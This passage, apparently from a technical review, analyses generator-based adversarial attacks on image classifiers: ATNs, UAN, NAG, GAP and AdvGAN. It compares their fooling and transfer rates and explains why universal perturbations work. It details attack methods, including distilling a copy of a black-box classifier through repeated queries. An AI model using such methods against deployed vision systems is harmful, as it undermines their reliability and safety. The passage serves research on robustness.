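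Cutting β to a tenth of its value raised success by 25 to 27 percentage points, but the digits looked less like the originals. Baluja and Fischer found no 0 that the generator could turn into a 1 at β = 0.010, though it could do so at the lower settings. Their tables don't give the size of the changes, so they don't show how much extra distortion each gain in success required.

When an attack succeeded, the classifier ranked the original digit second in 92% to 98% of cases, as the reranking was meant to ensure. Most altered digits kept their shape and empty background, and the typical change was a darker patch in a light stroke.

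Baluja and Fischer also gave the generators the activations of the classifier's last hidden layer as an extra input. In most settings, the generators reached the target label about as often as before, while the classifier ranked the original digit second slightly more often. An attacker using this version would have to run the target classifier on every new image, which loses one of the method's main advantages.

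Baluja and Fischer also tested whether one image could be turned into every digit. All ten generators succeeded on 283 of 1,000 test images. If each of the nine changes to a different digit succeeded independently 82.5% of the time, only about 18% of images would pass, so the failures seem to cluster on certain hard images. When the generators were applied one after another, each to the previous one's output, all ten succeeded on 741 images. But every pass faded the original digit further, and by the ninth most images were no longer recognisable. The higher count is therefore weak evidence about small perturbations.

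### Transfer between digit classifiers

Baluja and Fischer then showed the altered digits to four other classifiers, each trained on the same data and at least 98.5% accurate. The success rate fell from 82.5% on the target classifier to between 7.7% and 28.9% on the others. They also trained a new generator against three of the five classifiers at once by adding the output losses. In the table, an asterisk marks a classifier the generator was trained to attack.

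| Classifier tested | Trained on one classifier, β = 0.005 | Trained on three, β = 0.005 | Trained on three, β = 0.010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary target | 82.5%* | 93.6%* | 89.9%* |
| Same architecture, different starting weights | 15.7% | 34.7% | 37.9% |
| Three convolutional layers, 4 by 4 filters | 16.1% | 88.1%* | 83.9%* |
| Three convolutional layers, 3 by 3 filters | 7.7% | 82.7%* | 78.7%* |
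| One convolutional layer | 28.9% | 64.1% | 70.2% |

The classifier with the same architecture differed from the target only in its initial random weights. Yet the attack made it output the chosen digit on just 15.7% of images, because the generator had learned the peculiarities of one trained network.

Training against three classifiers roughly doubled success on the two that the generator had not attacked in training, but success was still below 40% on the copy with different starting weights. Attacks transferred slightly better at the higher, stricter β, so allowing larger changes would not have solved the problem alone. The comparison across columns is a little uncertain because the paper attributes the single-classifier figures to the generator with a fully connected output, but reports the 82.5% rate elsewhere for the deconvolutional generator.

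These figures are much lower than the fooling rates of 53% or more that the VGG-19 universal pattern achieved on every other network tested, but the ATN figures count only images that received one chosen digit. Baluja and Fischer do not report how many images received a different wrong digit. Targeted universal patterns, such as the later "sea lion" one, also transferred badly.

The reranking function puts the target class only narrowly ahead, which may have further reduced transfer to other classifiers. If an altered digit scores 0.54 for the target and 0.36 for the true class, a second classifier that weighs the strokes slightly differently can easily reverse the order. Baluja and Fischer did not test this by varying α.

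### Four target classes on ImageNet

In the ImageNet experiments, Baluja and Fischer attacked Inception ResNet v2, which was then among the best classifiers available and misclassified 19.9% of clean validation images. They chose four target classes and trained five generators for each, three that redraw the image and two that add a perturbation. Each of the 20 generators trained for only 6,400 steps of 20 images, in total about a tenth of the training set. The table shows the share of 1,000 altered validation images that the classifier assigned to the target class.

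| Generator | Parameters | Binoculars | Soccer ball | Volcano | Zebra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redraws the image, built on the target's early layers | 3.4 million | 83.0% | 92.1% | 88.1% | 88.2% |
| Redraws the image, with resizing layers | 3.8 million | 69.8% | 61.4% | 91.1% | 80.2% |
| Redraws the image, convolutional and deconvolutional | 12.8 million | 56.6% | 75.0% | 87.3% | 79.1% |
| Adds a perturbation, built on the target's early layers | 3.4 million | 66.0% | 56.5% | 0.2% | 43.2% |
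| Adds a perturbation, fully connected output | 233.7 million | 79.9% | 78.8% | 0.0% | 85.6% |

The training data did not include the validation images, so one short training run was enough to produce a network that could alter most new photographs to be classified as a target chosen in advance from 1,000 classes, without further optimisation. This is the paper's best evidence that the optimisation behind a targeted attack can be moved into training.

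Baluja and Fischer conclude that redrawing is the better approach. Much of the difference comes from the volcano class, where both perturbation generators failed completely. On the other three classes, the large perturbation generator averaged 81%, while two of the three redrawing networks averaged about 70%. The failures on volcano are odd because Baluja and Fischer had used it as the only target class when choosing the learning rate, α and β for all 20 networks. Each figure comes from a single trained network, so the failures could be due to unlucky training runs, but two on the same class make that less likely.

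The two designs also altered pictures differently. One redrawing network speckled a dog's face with orange dots, which led the classifier to label the picture "volcano". In a picture of a space shuttle, the generator darkened the lines on the tarmac, which changed the label to "zebra". The perturbation networks concentrated their changes at the edges and corners. Although they took each image as input, they mostly produced nearly the same perturbation for all of them.

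Baluja and Fischer thought the variety of the redrawn images might help defenders train classifiers on a wider range of attacks and help attackers escape detectors built for older methods, but they tested neither use. Training a generator took hours, compared with weeks for the classifier, so they suggested replacing generators regularly while the classifier trained.

### Fixed budgets and later tests

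The ImageNet results have no fixed perturbation budget. The weight β penalizes changes on average, but a generator can still change a difficult image a lot and an easy one only slightly. The 88% success rate therefore cannot be compared with rates for PGD or a universal perturbation at a fixed budget.

*Once a MAN* (Han, Dong and colleagues, 2019) later compared ATNs with other generators by rescaling every perturbation to the same Euclidean (L2) length. This was the length of a perturbation that changes every pixel value by 10 levels, nearly twice the usual L2 budget. An ATN trained for one target class made VGG-16 predict that class on 88.2% of ImageNet images, and ResNet-152 on 82.0%. The generator of Poursaeed and colleagues scored above 99% on both networks.

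The gap was wider when attacks were transferred between related networks. From ResNet-152 to ResNet-101, the ATN succeeded on 2.3% of images and Poursaeed and colleagues' generator on 73.5%. From VGG-16 to ResNet-152, the rates were 0.15% and 0.53%, so both almost always failed to make an unrelated ImageNet network predict a chosen class. The ATN transferred much better on the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset, with success rates of 37% to 72%. Han and colleagues ran these older methods as baselines for their own generator, and versions tuned by their inventors might have done better.

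Han and colleagues thought the biggest limitation of existing generators was that each target class needed its own network. Baluja and Fischer had trained generators for four ImageNet classes, and covering all 1,000 this way would take 1,000 generators. Han and colleagues instead gave the generator the target class as a second input, so that one network could target any class.

An attacker who will accept any wrong label can avoid this problem and may also get much better transfer. Dong, Zhang and Yu (2018), in *CAAD 2018*, kept the ATN's redrawing design but dropped the image-distance loss and capped every pixel change at 16 levels. They replaced the reranking function with a loss that first moves the image out of its original class and then widens the gap between the new label and the runner-up. They also added random noise to the altered images during training.

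This generator, trained only on the classifier Inception-v3, changed 97% of that network's labels and 89% to 97% of the labels of five other ordinary networks. PGD with the same cap changed 99% on Inception-v3 but only 9% to 22% on the other five. The generator also changed 83% and 80% of labels on two networks that had been trained on adversarial examples to resist attacks. Those figures fell to 58% and 47% when the generator was trained without the noise. A version trained against ten networks came second in the untargeted part of CAAD 2018, a competition on adversarial attacks and defences.

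The weak transfer seen in 2017 was therefore not an inherent result of training a network to produce adversarial images. Dong and colleagues changed the goal, the perturbation cap and the loss together, so their results don't show which change mattered most. Their cap of 16 levels was also generous. With caps of 2 to 6 levels, their generator did poorly even against Inception-v3, which an iterative gradient attack still fooled at a high rate.

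## 2017 to 2018: generators that produce perturbations

Baluja and Fischer's networks altered one image at a time. In December 2017 three groups applied the same idea to universal perturbations, each training a network whose output would fool a chosen classifier when added to almost any photograph. Hayes and Danezis called theirs a universal adversarial network (UAN). Poursaeed and colleagues presented generative adversarial perturbations (GAP), a design that can also take an image as its input. Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues wanted to produce many different patterns and named their method *NAG*, for "network for adversary generation". According to Hayes and Danezis, the three preprints appeared within four days of one another. In August 2017, before turning to universal patterns, Hayes and Danezis had described a different attack in *Machine Learning as an Adversarial Service*, in which a network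 learned to fool black-box classifiers.

In January 2018, *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced a fourth method, AdvGAN. Like an adversarial transformation network, it takes the image it will alter as input.

### The classifier in the discriminator's place

All four methods borrow from the generative adversarial network (GAN), a standard way to train a network to produce realistic images. An ordinary GAN trains two networks against each other. The generator turns a vector of random numbers into an image. The discriminator receives both real photographs and generated images and estimates how likely each is to be real. As the discriminator gets better at telling them apart, the generator has to produce more convincing images.

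UAN, NAG and GAP train only the generator. The classifier under attack replaces the discriminator, with its weights frozen, and its gradients are used to update the generator. The generator needs no example perturbations to imitate, because a perturbation only has to make the classifier err. A GAN that generates faces, by contrast, needs photographs of faces. Training is also simpler than for a GAN, because the classifier stays fixed and the generator just minimises a loss.

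| Method | Input to the generator | Added to the fooling loss | How the perturbation stays small |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAN | 100 random numbers | A penalty on the perturbation's size | Rescaling, starting at a tenth of the budget |
| NAG | 10 random numbers | A reward for varied effects on the classifier | An output function that cannot exceed the budget |
| GAP | A fixed random pattern, or the image | Nothing | Rescaling whenever the output exceeds the budget |
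| AdvGAN | The image | A discriminator, and a penalty above a chosen L2 length | The penalty in training, and an L-infinity cap in the tests |

### The universal adversarial network

The UAN's 100 input numbers come from a normal distribution. Five deconvolutional layers expand them into a small grid, and three fully connected layers turn the grid into a perturbation of 224 by 224 pixels. Hayes and Danezis rescale this perturbation, add it to a training image, clip the result to valid pixel values and pass it to the frozen classifier. They first set the scale to a tenth of the budget and raise it each time the loss stops falling.

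The loss for one image compares the probability of the original label c with that of its strongest rival:

Loss = max{log f_c(x + δ) − maxᵢ≠c log fᵢ(x + δ), −κ} + α‖δ‖ₚ.

Here f stands for the classifier's probabilities, κ for an optional safety margin and α for the weight on the perturbation's size. If the original label has probability 0.6 and the best rival 0.2, the difference of logarithms is log 3, or about 1.1. It reaches zero when the two tie. Hayes and Danezis set κ to 0, so the first term can't fall below zero, and a stronger perturbation can't lower it further for an image that already fools the classifier. Shafahi and colleagues later capped each image's loss for the same reason.

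The table gives error rates on 10,000 ImageNet images that neither attack had used. Hayes and Danezis ran the 2016 algorithm themselves.

| Target | No attack | UAN, L-infinity 10 | 2016 algorithm, L-infinity 10 | UAN, L2 2,000 | 2016 algorithm, L2 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 29.0% | 84.6% | 82.3% | 86.0% | 88.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 21.6% | 88.1% | 87.9% | 91.4% | 90.1% |
| Inception-v3 | 22.8% | 77.1% | 73.8% | 76.5% | 77.1% |

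Hayes and Danezis write that they consistently outperform the 2016 algorithm, but their results show this only under the L-infinity budget. Even there, the 0.2-point lead on ResNet-152 is practically a tie. The margins were larger on the small images of CIFAR-10, at 7 to 9 points. Under the L2 budget, the 2016 algorithm caused the higher error rate on unseen images for four of the six networks they tried across the two datasets.

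Comparisons with the other two generators are even less exact. In an appendix, Hayes and Danezis compare their error rate of 84.6% on VGG-19 with 80.1% for GAP and 83.8% for NAG. The other two numbers are fooling rates, a different measure, so a lead of less than a point over NAG means little. The UAN also learned from 40,000 images, while NAG's figure comes from training on 10,000. The same comparison lists GAP at 79.2% on Inception-v1 (GoogLeNet), but Poursaeed and colleagues report that figure for Inception-v3.

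The UAN could also produce perturbations meant to make a classifier output a chosen label. For three ImageNet classes picked at random, success rates ranged from 45% for "stone wall" on VGG-19 to 73% for "golf ball" on ResNet-152, and the golf-ball perturbations visibly contained a golf-ball texture.

The amount of training data mattered a lot, although Hayes and Danezis conclude that it did not. A UAN trained on 50 CIFAR-10 images fooled ResNet-101 on 17.1% of the validation set, compared with 80.2% after training on a fifth of the full collection. Beyond 80% of the collection, more images made almost no difference.

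Hayes and Danezis also retrained a CIFAR-10 classifier on the UAN's output, trained a new UAN against the retrained classifier, and repeated the cycle 20 times. Each retrained classifier recognised nearly all the images that had fooled its predecessor, but the new UAN could still fool it. The attack's success rate was only 25% lower at the end than at the start.

### NAG and its diversity term

NAG takes 10 random numbers between −1 and 1 as input. Inputs of 50 and 100 numbers gave similar fooling rates, but the perturbations looked less varied. A fully connected layer and a series of deconvolutional layers enlarge the input to the size of an image. The last step applies tanh and multiplies by 10, so every value the generator outputs is within the L-infinity budget.

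The fooling loss for one image is −log(1 − q), where q is the probability that the classifier still gives the original label after the perturbation. The loss is 2.30 at q = 0.9, 0.69 at 0.5, and 0.11 at 0.1, and it can't fall below zero. Images that the classifier is still likely to give their original label therefore dominate training.

With this loss alone, the generator could ignore its random input and return the same good pattern every time. Mopuri and colleagues therefore add a diversity term. In each training step they generate as many perturbations as there are images in the batch and add one to each image. They then shuffle the perturbations and add them to the same images again, so each image x appears once with a pattern δ and once with a different pattern δ′. The full loss is

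Loss = −log(1 − q) − λ · d(f(x + δ), f(x + δ′)),

where d is the cosine distance between the classifier's two lists of probabilities and λ is 1. The reward depends on the classifier's output and takes no account of the pixels. Two patterns that look alike can still earn it if they send the same photograph to different labels.

*NAG* reports a mean fooling rate of 65.68%, compared with 57.66% for the 2016 algorithm. Both averages mix attacks on the network used in training with attacks on other networks. NAG's average covers 49 pairs of training and target networks instead of 36, because it includes ResNet-50, for which the 2016 paper has no figures. The next table separates the two kinds of attack for the 36 pairs that both averages cover.

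| Mean fooling rate | NAG | 2016 algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| All 36 shared combinations | 66.9% | 57.7% |
| On the network used in training (6) | 88.3% | 84.3% |
| On other networks (30) | 62.6% | 52.3% |

Leaving out ResNet-50 slightly widens NAG's lead, and most of the lead comes from transfer. The 2016 algorithm did better in only three combinations, all with VGG-16 as the training network. NAG's figures are averages over 100 generated patterns for the training network and 10 for each of the others. Transfer could vary widely between patterns. From VGG-F to VGG-16, the mean was 52.9%, with a standard deviation of 8.5 points.

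Training on several networks at once helped further. A generator trained against four networks fooled three others on an average of 76.4% of images, compared with 60.2% to 71.3% for generators trained against just one of the four. Using more training images also raised the fooling rate. On ResNet-152, it rose from 61.5% with 1,000 images to 87.2% with 10,000 and 91.2% with 50,000.

### How different are the patterns?

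The NAG paper justifies its method partly by claiming that separate runs of the 2016 algorithm end up with "very close perturbations in the space". Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had taken the low inner products between their GoogLeNet patterns (at most 0.1) as evidence of the opposite, but the two groups were measuring different things.

An inner product compares each pixel in one pattern with the pixel at the same position in another. Shifting a row of stripes with the values (1, 1, −1, −1) by one pixel gives (−1, 1, 1, −1). The stripes look the same, but their inner product is −1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 0, so the two vectors are perpendicular. Universal perturbations consist largely of repeated textures, and small shifts can have the same effect on them. This could explain why the 2016 patterns looked alike but were almost perpendicular.

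Two patterns with an inner product of 0.1 can still have something in common. Two unrelated patterns of random noise, each with 150,528 values, would typically have an inner product of about 0.003 in size. If some pairs came close to the reported limit of 0.1, they had far more in common than chance would produce.

*NAG* instead relies on a figure and a count of labels. The figure shows several GoogLeNet patterns from each method, and the 2016 patterns do look much more alike. In the count, with NAG's patterns added to 50,000 images, 257 classes accounted for 95% of the labels that VGG-F assigned, compared with 173 for the 2016 method. Neither the figure nor the count measures distance between patterns, so neither supports the phrase "very close in the space", and the inner products contradict it. The evidence better supports a claim about how the patterns look and what labels they produce.

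Even the label count needs some care. NAG's figure averages over ten patterns, and ten patterns that each favour a few labels will together cover more labels than one. Mopuri and colleagues do not say how many 2016 patterns they used for the comparison. The count also rises when an attack gets weaker, since images that keep their original labels are spread over all 1,000 classes. That probably explains part of the trade-off they found on ResNet-50:

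| Weight λ on diversity | Fooling rate | Classes covering 95% of labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89.0% | 253 |
| 1 | 86.6% | 315 |
| 10 | 76.3% | 348 |

Hayes and Danezis measured both aspects on their own generator by comparing pairs of its outputs as they trained a UAN against VGG-19. They used mean squared error, which compares images pixel by pixel, and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local structure and equals 1 for identical images. The squared error kept growing, while the SSIM rose from near zero to a high level but never passed 0.8. The generator was making different arrangements of a similar texture, which fits both sides of the dispute. This variety did not noticeably weaken the attack. On CIFAR-10, UANs trained on a single fixed noise vector had error rates within one point of those trained on fresh noise.

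### GAP's universal attack

GAP uses the same design for universal and image-conditioned attacks, whether targeted or untargeted. In the universal version, the generator receives a fixed image of random values. Poursaeed and colleagues tried two image-to-image translation networks as the generator: U-Net, which connects its early layers directly to its late ones, and the ResNet generator that Johnson and colleagues had used for fast style transfer.

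A scaling step then multiplies the output by min(1, ε/‖δ‖ₚ), which reduces its norm to the limit ε if it is larger and otherwise leaves the output unchanged. Poursaeed and colleagues give this fixed limit as one difference between their method and Baluja and Fischer's.

The untargeted loss is −log H, where H is the cross-entropy between the classifier's output and the true label. Cross-entropy grows without limit as the probability of the true label approaches zero, but its logarithm grows much more slowly, so increasing the error on an image that is already badly misclassified reduces the loss less. Another version pushes every image towards the class that the classifier rates least likely, with similar results. For a targeted attack, the loss is log H with the chosen label in place of the true one.

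In its universal form, GAP gives the generator a fixed input, so the generator has only one output. Training therefore optimises a single pattern indirectly, by adjusting the generator's weights instead of the pixels. Poursaeed and colleagues say that other input patterns would give other perturbations, but they do not test how much these would differ.

| Budget | Target | GAP | 2016 algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
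| L2, 2,000 | VGG-16 | 93.9% | 90.3% |
| L2, 2,000 | VGG-19 | 94.9% | 84.5% |
| L2, 2,000 | ResNet-152 | 79.5% | 88.5% |
| L-infinity, 10 | VGG-16 | 83.7% | 78.3% |
| L-infinity, 10 | VGG-19 | 80.1% | 77.8% |
| L-infinity, 10 | Inception-v3 for GAP, GoogLeNet for the 2016 algorithm | 82.7% | 78.9% |

GAP had a higher fooling rate than the 2016 algorithm on both VGG networks under both budgets. On ResNet-152 its rate was 9 points lower under the L2 budget, and Poursaeed and colleagues give no L-infinity result for that network. The shortfall does not seem inherent in the design. In *Transferable Universal Adversarial Perturbations Using Generative Models* (2021), Hashemi, Bär and colleagues built on GAP and added a loss term that raises the activations in the classifier's first layer. Their generator fooled ResNet-152 on 88.7% of images under the same L2 budget, level with the 2016 algorithm.

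The last row of the table compares Inception-v3 with GoogLeNet, an earlier and different network, because Poursaeed and colleagues had no 2016 figure for Inception-v3. They explain this in one footnote and state in another that this result came from a different loss from the others. Later papers leave out the footnotes. The survey by Zhang and colleagues lists the 82.7% under GoogLeNet, while Hashemi and colleagues list it under ResNet-152 and include it in the average that they beat by 11 points.

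Poursaeed and colleagues also trained universal patterns to make Inception-v3 assign a chosen label. Averaged over ten random target classes, 52.0% of images received that label, compared with 89.1% when the generator took each image as input. As with the UAN, the patterns contained shapes that resembled the target. Even an untargeted L2 pattern for VGG-16 had a shape like a bird in its top left corner. Under the L-infinity budget, where any unchanged area leaves part of the allowance unused, the generator spread its changes over the whole picture.

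### Transfer between networks

The next table shows how GAP's untargeted universal patterns did on other networks, under the L2 budget of 2,000.

| Trained on | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 93.9% | 89.6% | 52.2% |
| VGG-19 | 88.0% | 94.9% | 49.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 31.9% | 30.6% | 79.5% |
| VGG-16 and VGG-19 together | 90.5% | 90.1% | 54.1% |

The two VGG networks differ by only three layers, and patterns transfer easily between them. Patterns transfer much less well from the VGG networks to ResNet-152, and even less well in the other direction. Poursaeed and colleagues conclude that joint training improves transfer, but the table has only one test of this, on ResNet-152, where adding a second surrogate improved the result by 2 points over training on VGG-16 alone. NAG's ensemble gained more, perhaps because its four networks were less similar.

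When Hashemi and colleagues ran GAP under the L-infinity budget of 10, the stronger direction of transfer reversed. Patterns trained on ResNet-152 fooled VGG-16 on 70.5% of images, while patterns trained on VGG-16 fooled ResNet-152 on only 30.3%. The 2016 algorithm had reached 63.4% from VGG-16 to ResNet-152. The two sets of GAP experiments differ in budget and generator architecture, since Poursaeed and colleagues used U-Net for L2 and the ResNet generator for L-infinity. An attacker therefore could not tell from either table alone which surrogate to choose.

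### Generators and direct optimisation

GAP and NAG improved on the 2016 algorithm, as did direct optimisation. Under the L-infinity budget, the 2020 mini-batch method with Adam beat GAP by 11 points and NAG by 17 on VGG-16, but NAG was slightly ahead on GoogLeNet. Zhang and colleagues conclude in their survey that having to train a generator is a drawback, since direct optimisation can do as well or better without one.

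These figures come from papers with different losses and training procedures. Weng and colleagues tested the same losses both with a generator and by updating the pattern directly, and found no significant difference in fooling rate between the two methods. The choice of loss mattered more, and the best one overall for untargeted attacks increased the angle between the classifier's score vectors for the clean and perturbed images.

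If an attacker needs only one fixed pattern, therefore, a generator adds work without making the attack stronger. It is worth using when the attacker wants many patterns, as with NAG, or a perturbation fitted to each image. GAP and NAG are still standard baselines, and *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025) includes both at the same budget of 10.

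### GAP's speed

Poursaeed and colleagues found that the image-conditioned version took an average of 0.28 milliseconds per image for targeted attacks on Inception-v3 when run on Titan Xp graphics processors.

They also attacked semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on. The goal was to make the network output a label map the attacker chose. One universal pattern with a budget of 10 made 92.1% of pixels match that map, compared with 91.0% for an earlier iterative method. The image-conditioned generators were far slower here, at 133 milliseconds per image for U-Net and 336 for the ResNet generator, which is too slow for video at 25 frames per second.

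The street scenes measured 1,024 by 512 pixels, roughly six times as many as Inception-v3's usual input of 299 by 299. That difference can't explain why a generator took 470 to 1,200 times as long. One possible explanation is that the classification images went through the processor in large batches, in which case 0.28 milliseconds reflects the average output rate and is a poor guide to the delay for a single frame. Poursaeed and colleagues do not give the batch size.

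### AdvGAN brings back the discriminator

AdvGAN keeps the frozen classifier and adds a real discriminator beside it. The generator G reads an image x and outputs a perturbation G(x). The altered image x + G(x) goes to both networks, and training combines three losses:

L = L_adv + α · L_GAN + β · L_hinge.

L_adv decreases as the classifier's output moves closer to the attacker's target label. L_GAN is the standard GAN loss, which trains the discriminator to tell altered images from real ones and the generator to produce altered images that the discriminator mistakes for real. L_hinge is max(0, ‖G(x)‖₂ − c), which is zero until the length of the perturbation G(x) exceeds c and then equals the excess.

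Xiao and colleagues tested each part's contribution on MNIST digits, limiting the change in each pixel to 0.3 on the 0 to 1 scale. With only the classifier's loss and a plain penalty on the perturbation's length, similar to Baluja and Fischer's objective, the attack succeeded on 86.2% of images. Replacing the plain penalty with the hinge raised this to 91.1%, and adding the discriminator raised it to 98.3%.

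Poursaeed and colleagues had also tried adding a discriminator's loss for universal perturbations and found that it "led to sub-optimal results", but they give no figures. Their result may differ from AdvGAN's because a universal pattern is the same in every image, so a discriminator can learn to recognise it and the generator can avoid detection only by weakening it. AdvGAN can hide its changes in each digit, and in the black-box tests its perturbations tended to emphasise the existing strokes. Neither group tested this explanation. It is also unclear why a loss term that rewards only realism should make the classifier err more often, and a single experiment on digits is weak evidence for using a discriminator on photographs.

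Xiao and colleagues tested whether their altered photographs looked realistic. They altered 100 images to fool Inception-v3 with a budget of 0.01 (about 2.5 of 255 levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1), and the model assigned every image its randomly chosen target label. Fifty online workers saw pairs of original and altered images for two seconds each and picked the more realistic one. They chose the altered image 49.4% of the time, about what guessing would give. But changes this small are hard to see whatever method produces them, and the study included no images from a generator trained without a discriminator.

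AdvGAN needed less than 0.01 seconds to produce 1,000 adversarial images, compared with 0.06 seconds for FGSM and more than three hours for an optimisation attack. These times exclude training the generator. In *AdvGAN++*, Mangla (2019) used latent features, a network's internal representation of an image, and reported higher success rates than AdvGAN's. Baluja and Fischer had seen little gain in success when they gave their digit generators a similar input.

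### Copying a black box

AdvGAN also adds a way to attack a classifier that can be queried but whose gradients are unavailable. The attacker trains a local copy to reproduce the target's output probabilities, a technique called distillation, and then trains the generator against the copy.

In the static version, the attacker fits the copy to ordinary images once. The trouble is that the copy may agree with the target on ordinary images and disagree on adversarial ones, which it has never seen. The dynamic version therefore alternates between two steps:

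1. Train the generator and discriminator for a while against the current copy.
2. Send the new adversarial images to the target, record its answers, and retrain the copy on these together with the original images.

| Target | Static copy | Dynamic copy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, model A | 30.7% | 93.4% |
| MNIST, model B | 66.6% | 90.1% |
| MNIST, model C | 87.3% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 10.3% | 78.5% |
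| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 13.3% | 81.8% |

The static copy worked well only against model C, whose architecture the MNIST copy shared. Dynamic distillation largely removed the dependence on a shared architecture, and Xiao and colleagues say the attack does not rely on transfer. But the generator still learns from a surrogate's gradients, and the attack succeeds because repeated queries make the surrogate behave more like the target. It therefore requires a service that returns full probabilities and allows many queries. Xiao and colleagues do not report how many queries they used to train the generator, which needs none after training.

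AdvGAN did much worse against classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples. When Xiao and colleagues trained the generator on an undefended MNIST model and tested it on defended versions, between 5.6% and 18.7% of attacks succeeded. Its success rate was still higher than that of FGSM or the optimisation attack in all but one case.

AdvGAN also took first place among black-box attacks in the *MNIST challenge* of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), a public contest to fool a defended digit classifier whose weights they kept secret. The abstract of the AdvGAN paper reports that the attack "placed the first with 92.76% accuracy". This figure is the classifier's accuracy on the altered digits, not the attack's success rate, so the attack caused errors on about 7% of them.

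## What the methods share and why one perturbation can work on many images

Almost all the attacks described so far solve the same optimisation problem under different restrictions. The formulation of this problem shows which attack should be strongest against the model used in training, but not why the most restricted attack, a single fixed pattern, works on most images. Researchers have proposed several explanations for this.

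### One objective

Let f be the frozen model, x an image and z a list of random numbers. A function g with parameters θ produces the perturbation. The attacker chooses θ to maximise

Average over x and z of L(f(x + g(x, z; θ))), with ‖g(x, z; θ)‖ₚ ≤ ε for every x and z.

The loss L rises as the model's output moves away from the original label or, in a targeted attack, towards the chosen label. The attacks differ in what g is allowed to depend on.

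| Form of g | Attack | What the optimisation adjusts |
|---|---|---|
| The same δ for every input | Universal perturbation | The pixel values of one pattern |
| g(z; θ) | Noise-conditioned generator, such as a UAN or NAG | The weights of a network |
| g(x; θ) | Image-conditioned generator, such as an ATN or AdvGAN | The weights of a network |
| A separate δ for each x | Per-image attack, such as PGD | The pixel values of a new perturbation each time |

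GAP's universal version belongs in the first row, because its generator always receives the same input. Some methods depart slightly from the formula. Baluja and Fischer penalise the size of the change instead of capping it, NAG adds a reward for variety, and Fast Feature Fool maximises activations instead of a loss on the output.

### Which attack should be strongest

Let A(δ) be the average loss when the attacker adds the same δ to every image. The best universal perturbation is the δ that maximizes A. A noise-conditioned generator cannot achieve a higher average loss, because its random input carries no information about the image. Its average loss is therefore the average of A over the patterns it produces, which can't exceed the maximum of A.

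An image-conditioned g can do at least as well as a fixed pattern, since it is free to return the same pattern for every image, and it can do better by adapting. A per-image attack picks the best δ for each x separately, so no function of x can beat it. For the best achievable average loss, then,

fixed pattern = noise-conditioned ≤ image-conditioned ≤ per-image.

The same argument applies to the fooling rate if L is 1 when the label changes and 0 otherwise. For example, the earlier two-pixel classifier labels an image A when its pixels sum to more than 0, and the three images were (1, 0), (0.5, 1) and (−1, −1). With an L-infinity budget of 1.1, subtracting 1.1 from both pixels changes the first two labels, and adding 1.1 changes only the third, so the best fixed pattern fools two of the three images. A generator that picked randomly between these two patterns with equal probability would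 fool half of the images on average. A function that subtracts 1.1 from both pixels when their sum is positive and adds 1.1 when it is negative fools all three.

A noise-conditioned generator can produce a variety of perturbations. In an example from *NAG*, four patterns from one generator, each added to the same photograph, led GoogLeNet to four different wrong labels.

Trained networks may not follow this ordering, because it applies to the best possible g and training may end far from it. The network may also fit its training images better than new ones, and a higher average loss does not always mean more changed labels. A convolutional generator also can't easily ignore the photograph and draw a particular shape in one corner, because its layers treat every part of a picture alike except near the borders. GAP's universal version avoids this difficulty because its fixed random input has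 different values at different positions.

The ordering also holds only for the model whose loss the attacker maximises. For example, PGD did slightly better than Dong and colleagues' generator on Inception-v3 but much worse on other networks.

### Boundaries that face the same way

The first explanation of universal perturbations was geometric. A random vector in a space of d dimensions has only about 1/√d of its length along any given direction. Random noise therefore has to be roughly √d times as long as the smallest change that pushes an image across its nearest decision boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported that random noise must have a length of about 20,000 to do this for most ImageNet pictures, ten times their L2 budget of 2,000. With d around 150,000, this implies that the smallest change is only about 50 long.

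"Universal adversarial perturbations" argues that if the decision boundaries near different images faced in unrelated directions, the best universal perturbation would have to be about as long as random noise. A shorter perturbation, of length 2,000, is enough, so the directions must be related.

To measure this, they computed the smallest perturbation for each image in a sample. Such a perturbation is normal (perpendicular) to the boundary it reaches. They scaled the normals to length 1, made them the columns of a matrix and computed its singular values, which show how many directions account for most of the columns. The values fall slowly when the columns are random, but they fell quickly for CaffeNet, so a subspace of few dimensions contains most of the normals.

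"Universal adversarial perturbations" then drew a random vector from the subspace spanned by the first 100 singular vectors and added it to images that had not been used to find the subspace.

| Perturbation of L2 length 2,000 | Fooling rate on CaffeNet |
|---|---|
| Random direction among all pixel values | 10% |
| Random direction in the 100-dimensional subspace | 38% |
| Universal perturbation from the 2016 algorithm | 85% |

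A rough calculation gives a similar figure for the middle row. In 100 dimensions, a random vector of length 2,000 typically has a component of about 200 along the normal to a given boundary. That is well above the 50 needed to cross it, but half the time the component points away from the boundary. If the boundaries were flat and every normal lay inside the subspace, the vector would cross the nearest boundary in about 40% of cases. The close match is partly luck, since distances vary from image to image. The same calculation gives a rate of almost zero for fully random noise, but the measured rate was 10%.

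The 2016 algorithm does better than a random draw from the shared subspace because it selects a direction that fools the classifier on many images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore called the subspace only part of the explanation.

### Boundaries that curve the same way

As the toy case showed, the flat-boundary explanation has a weakness, because a step that carries one image across the boundary may carry another farther from it. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) proved a guarantee for flat boundaries in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*. Suppose every image lies at distance 1 from its nearest boundary and all the boundary normals lie in an m-dimensional subspace. Then there is a vector v, no longer than √(em)/s with e ≈ 2.718, such that for all but a share s of the images, either v or −v changes the label.

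With m = 100 and s = 0.2, the limit is 82 times the distance to the boundary, compared with about 390 times for random noise. But the paper reports that in deep networks m is typically larger than the number of classes, and with m = 1,000 the limit rises to 261 times the distance. The theorem also allows the sign to differ from image to image, while a universal perturbation must use the same sign for all of them.

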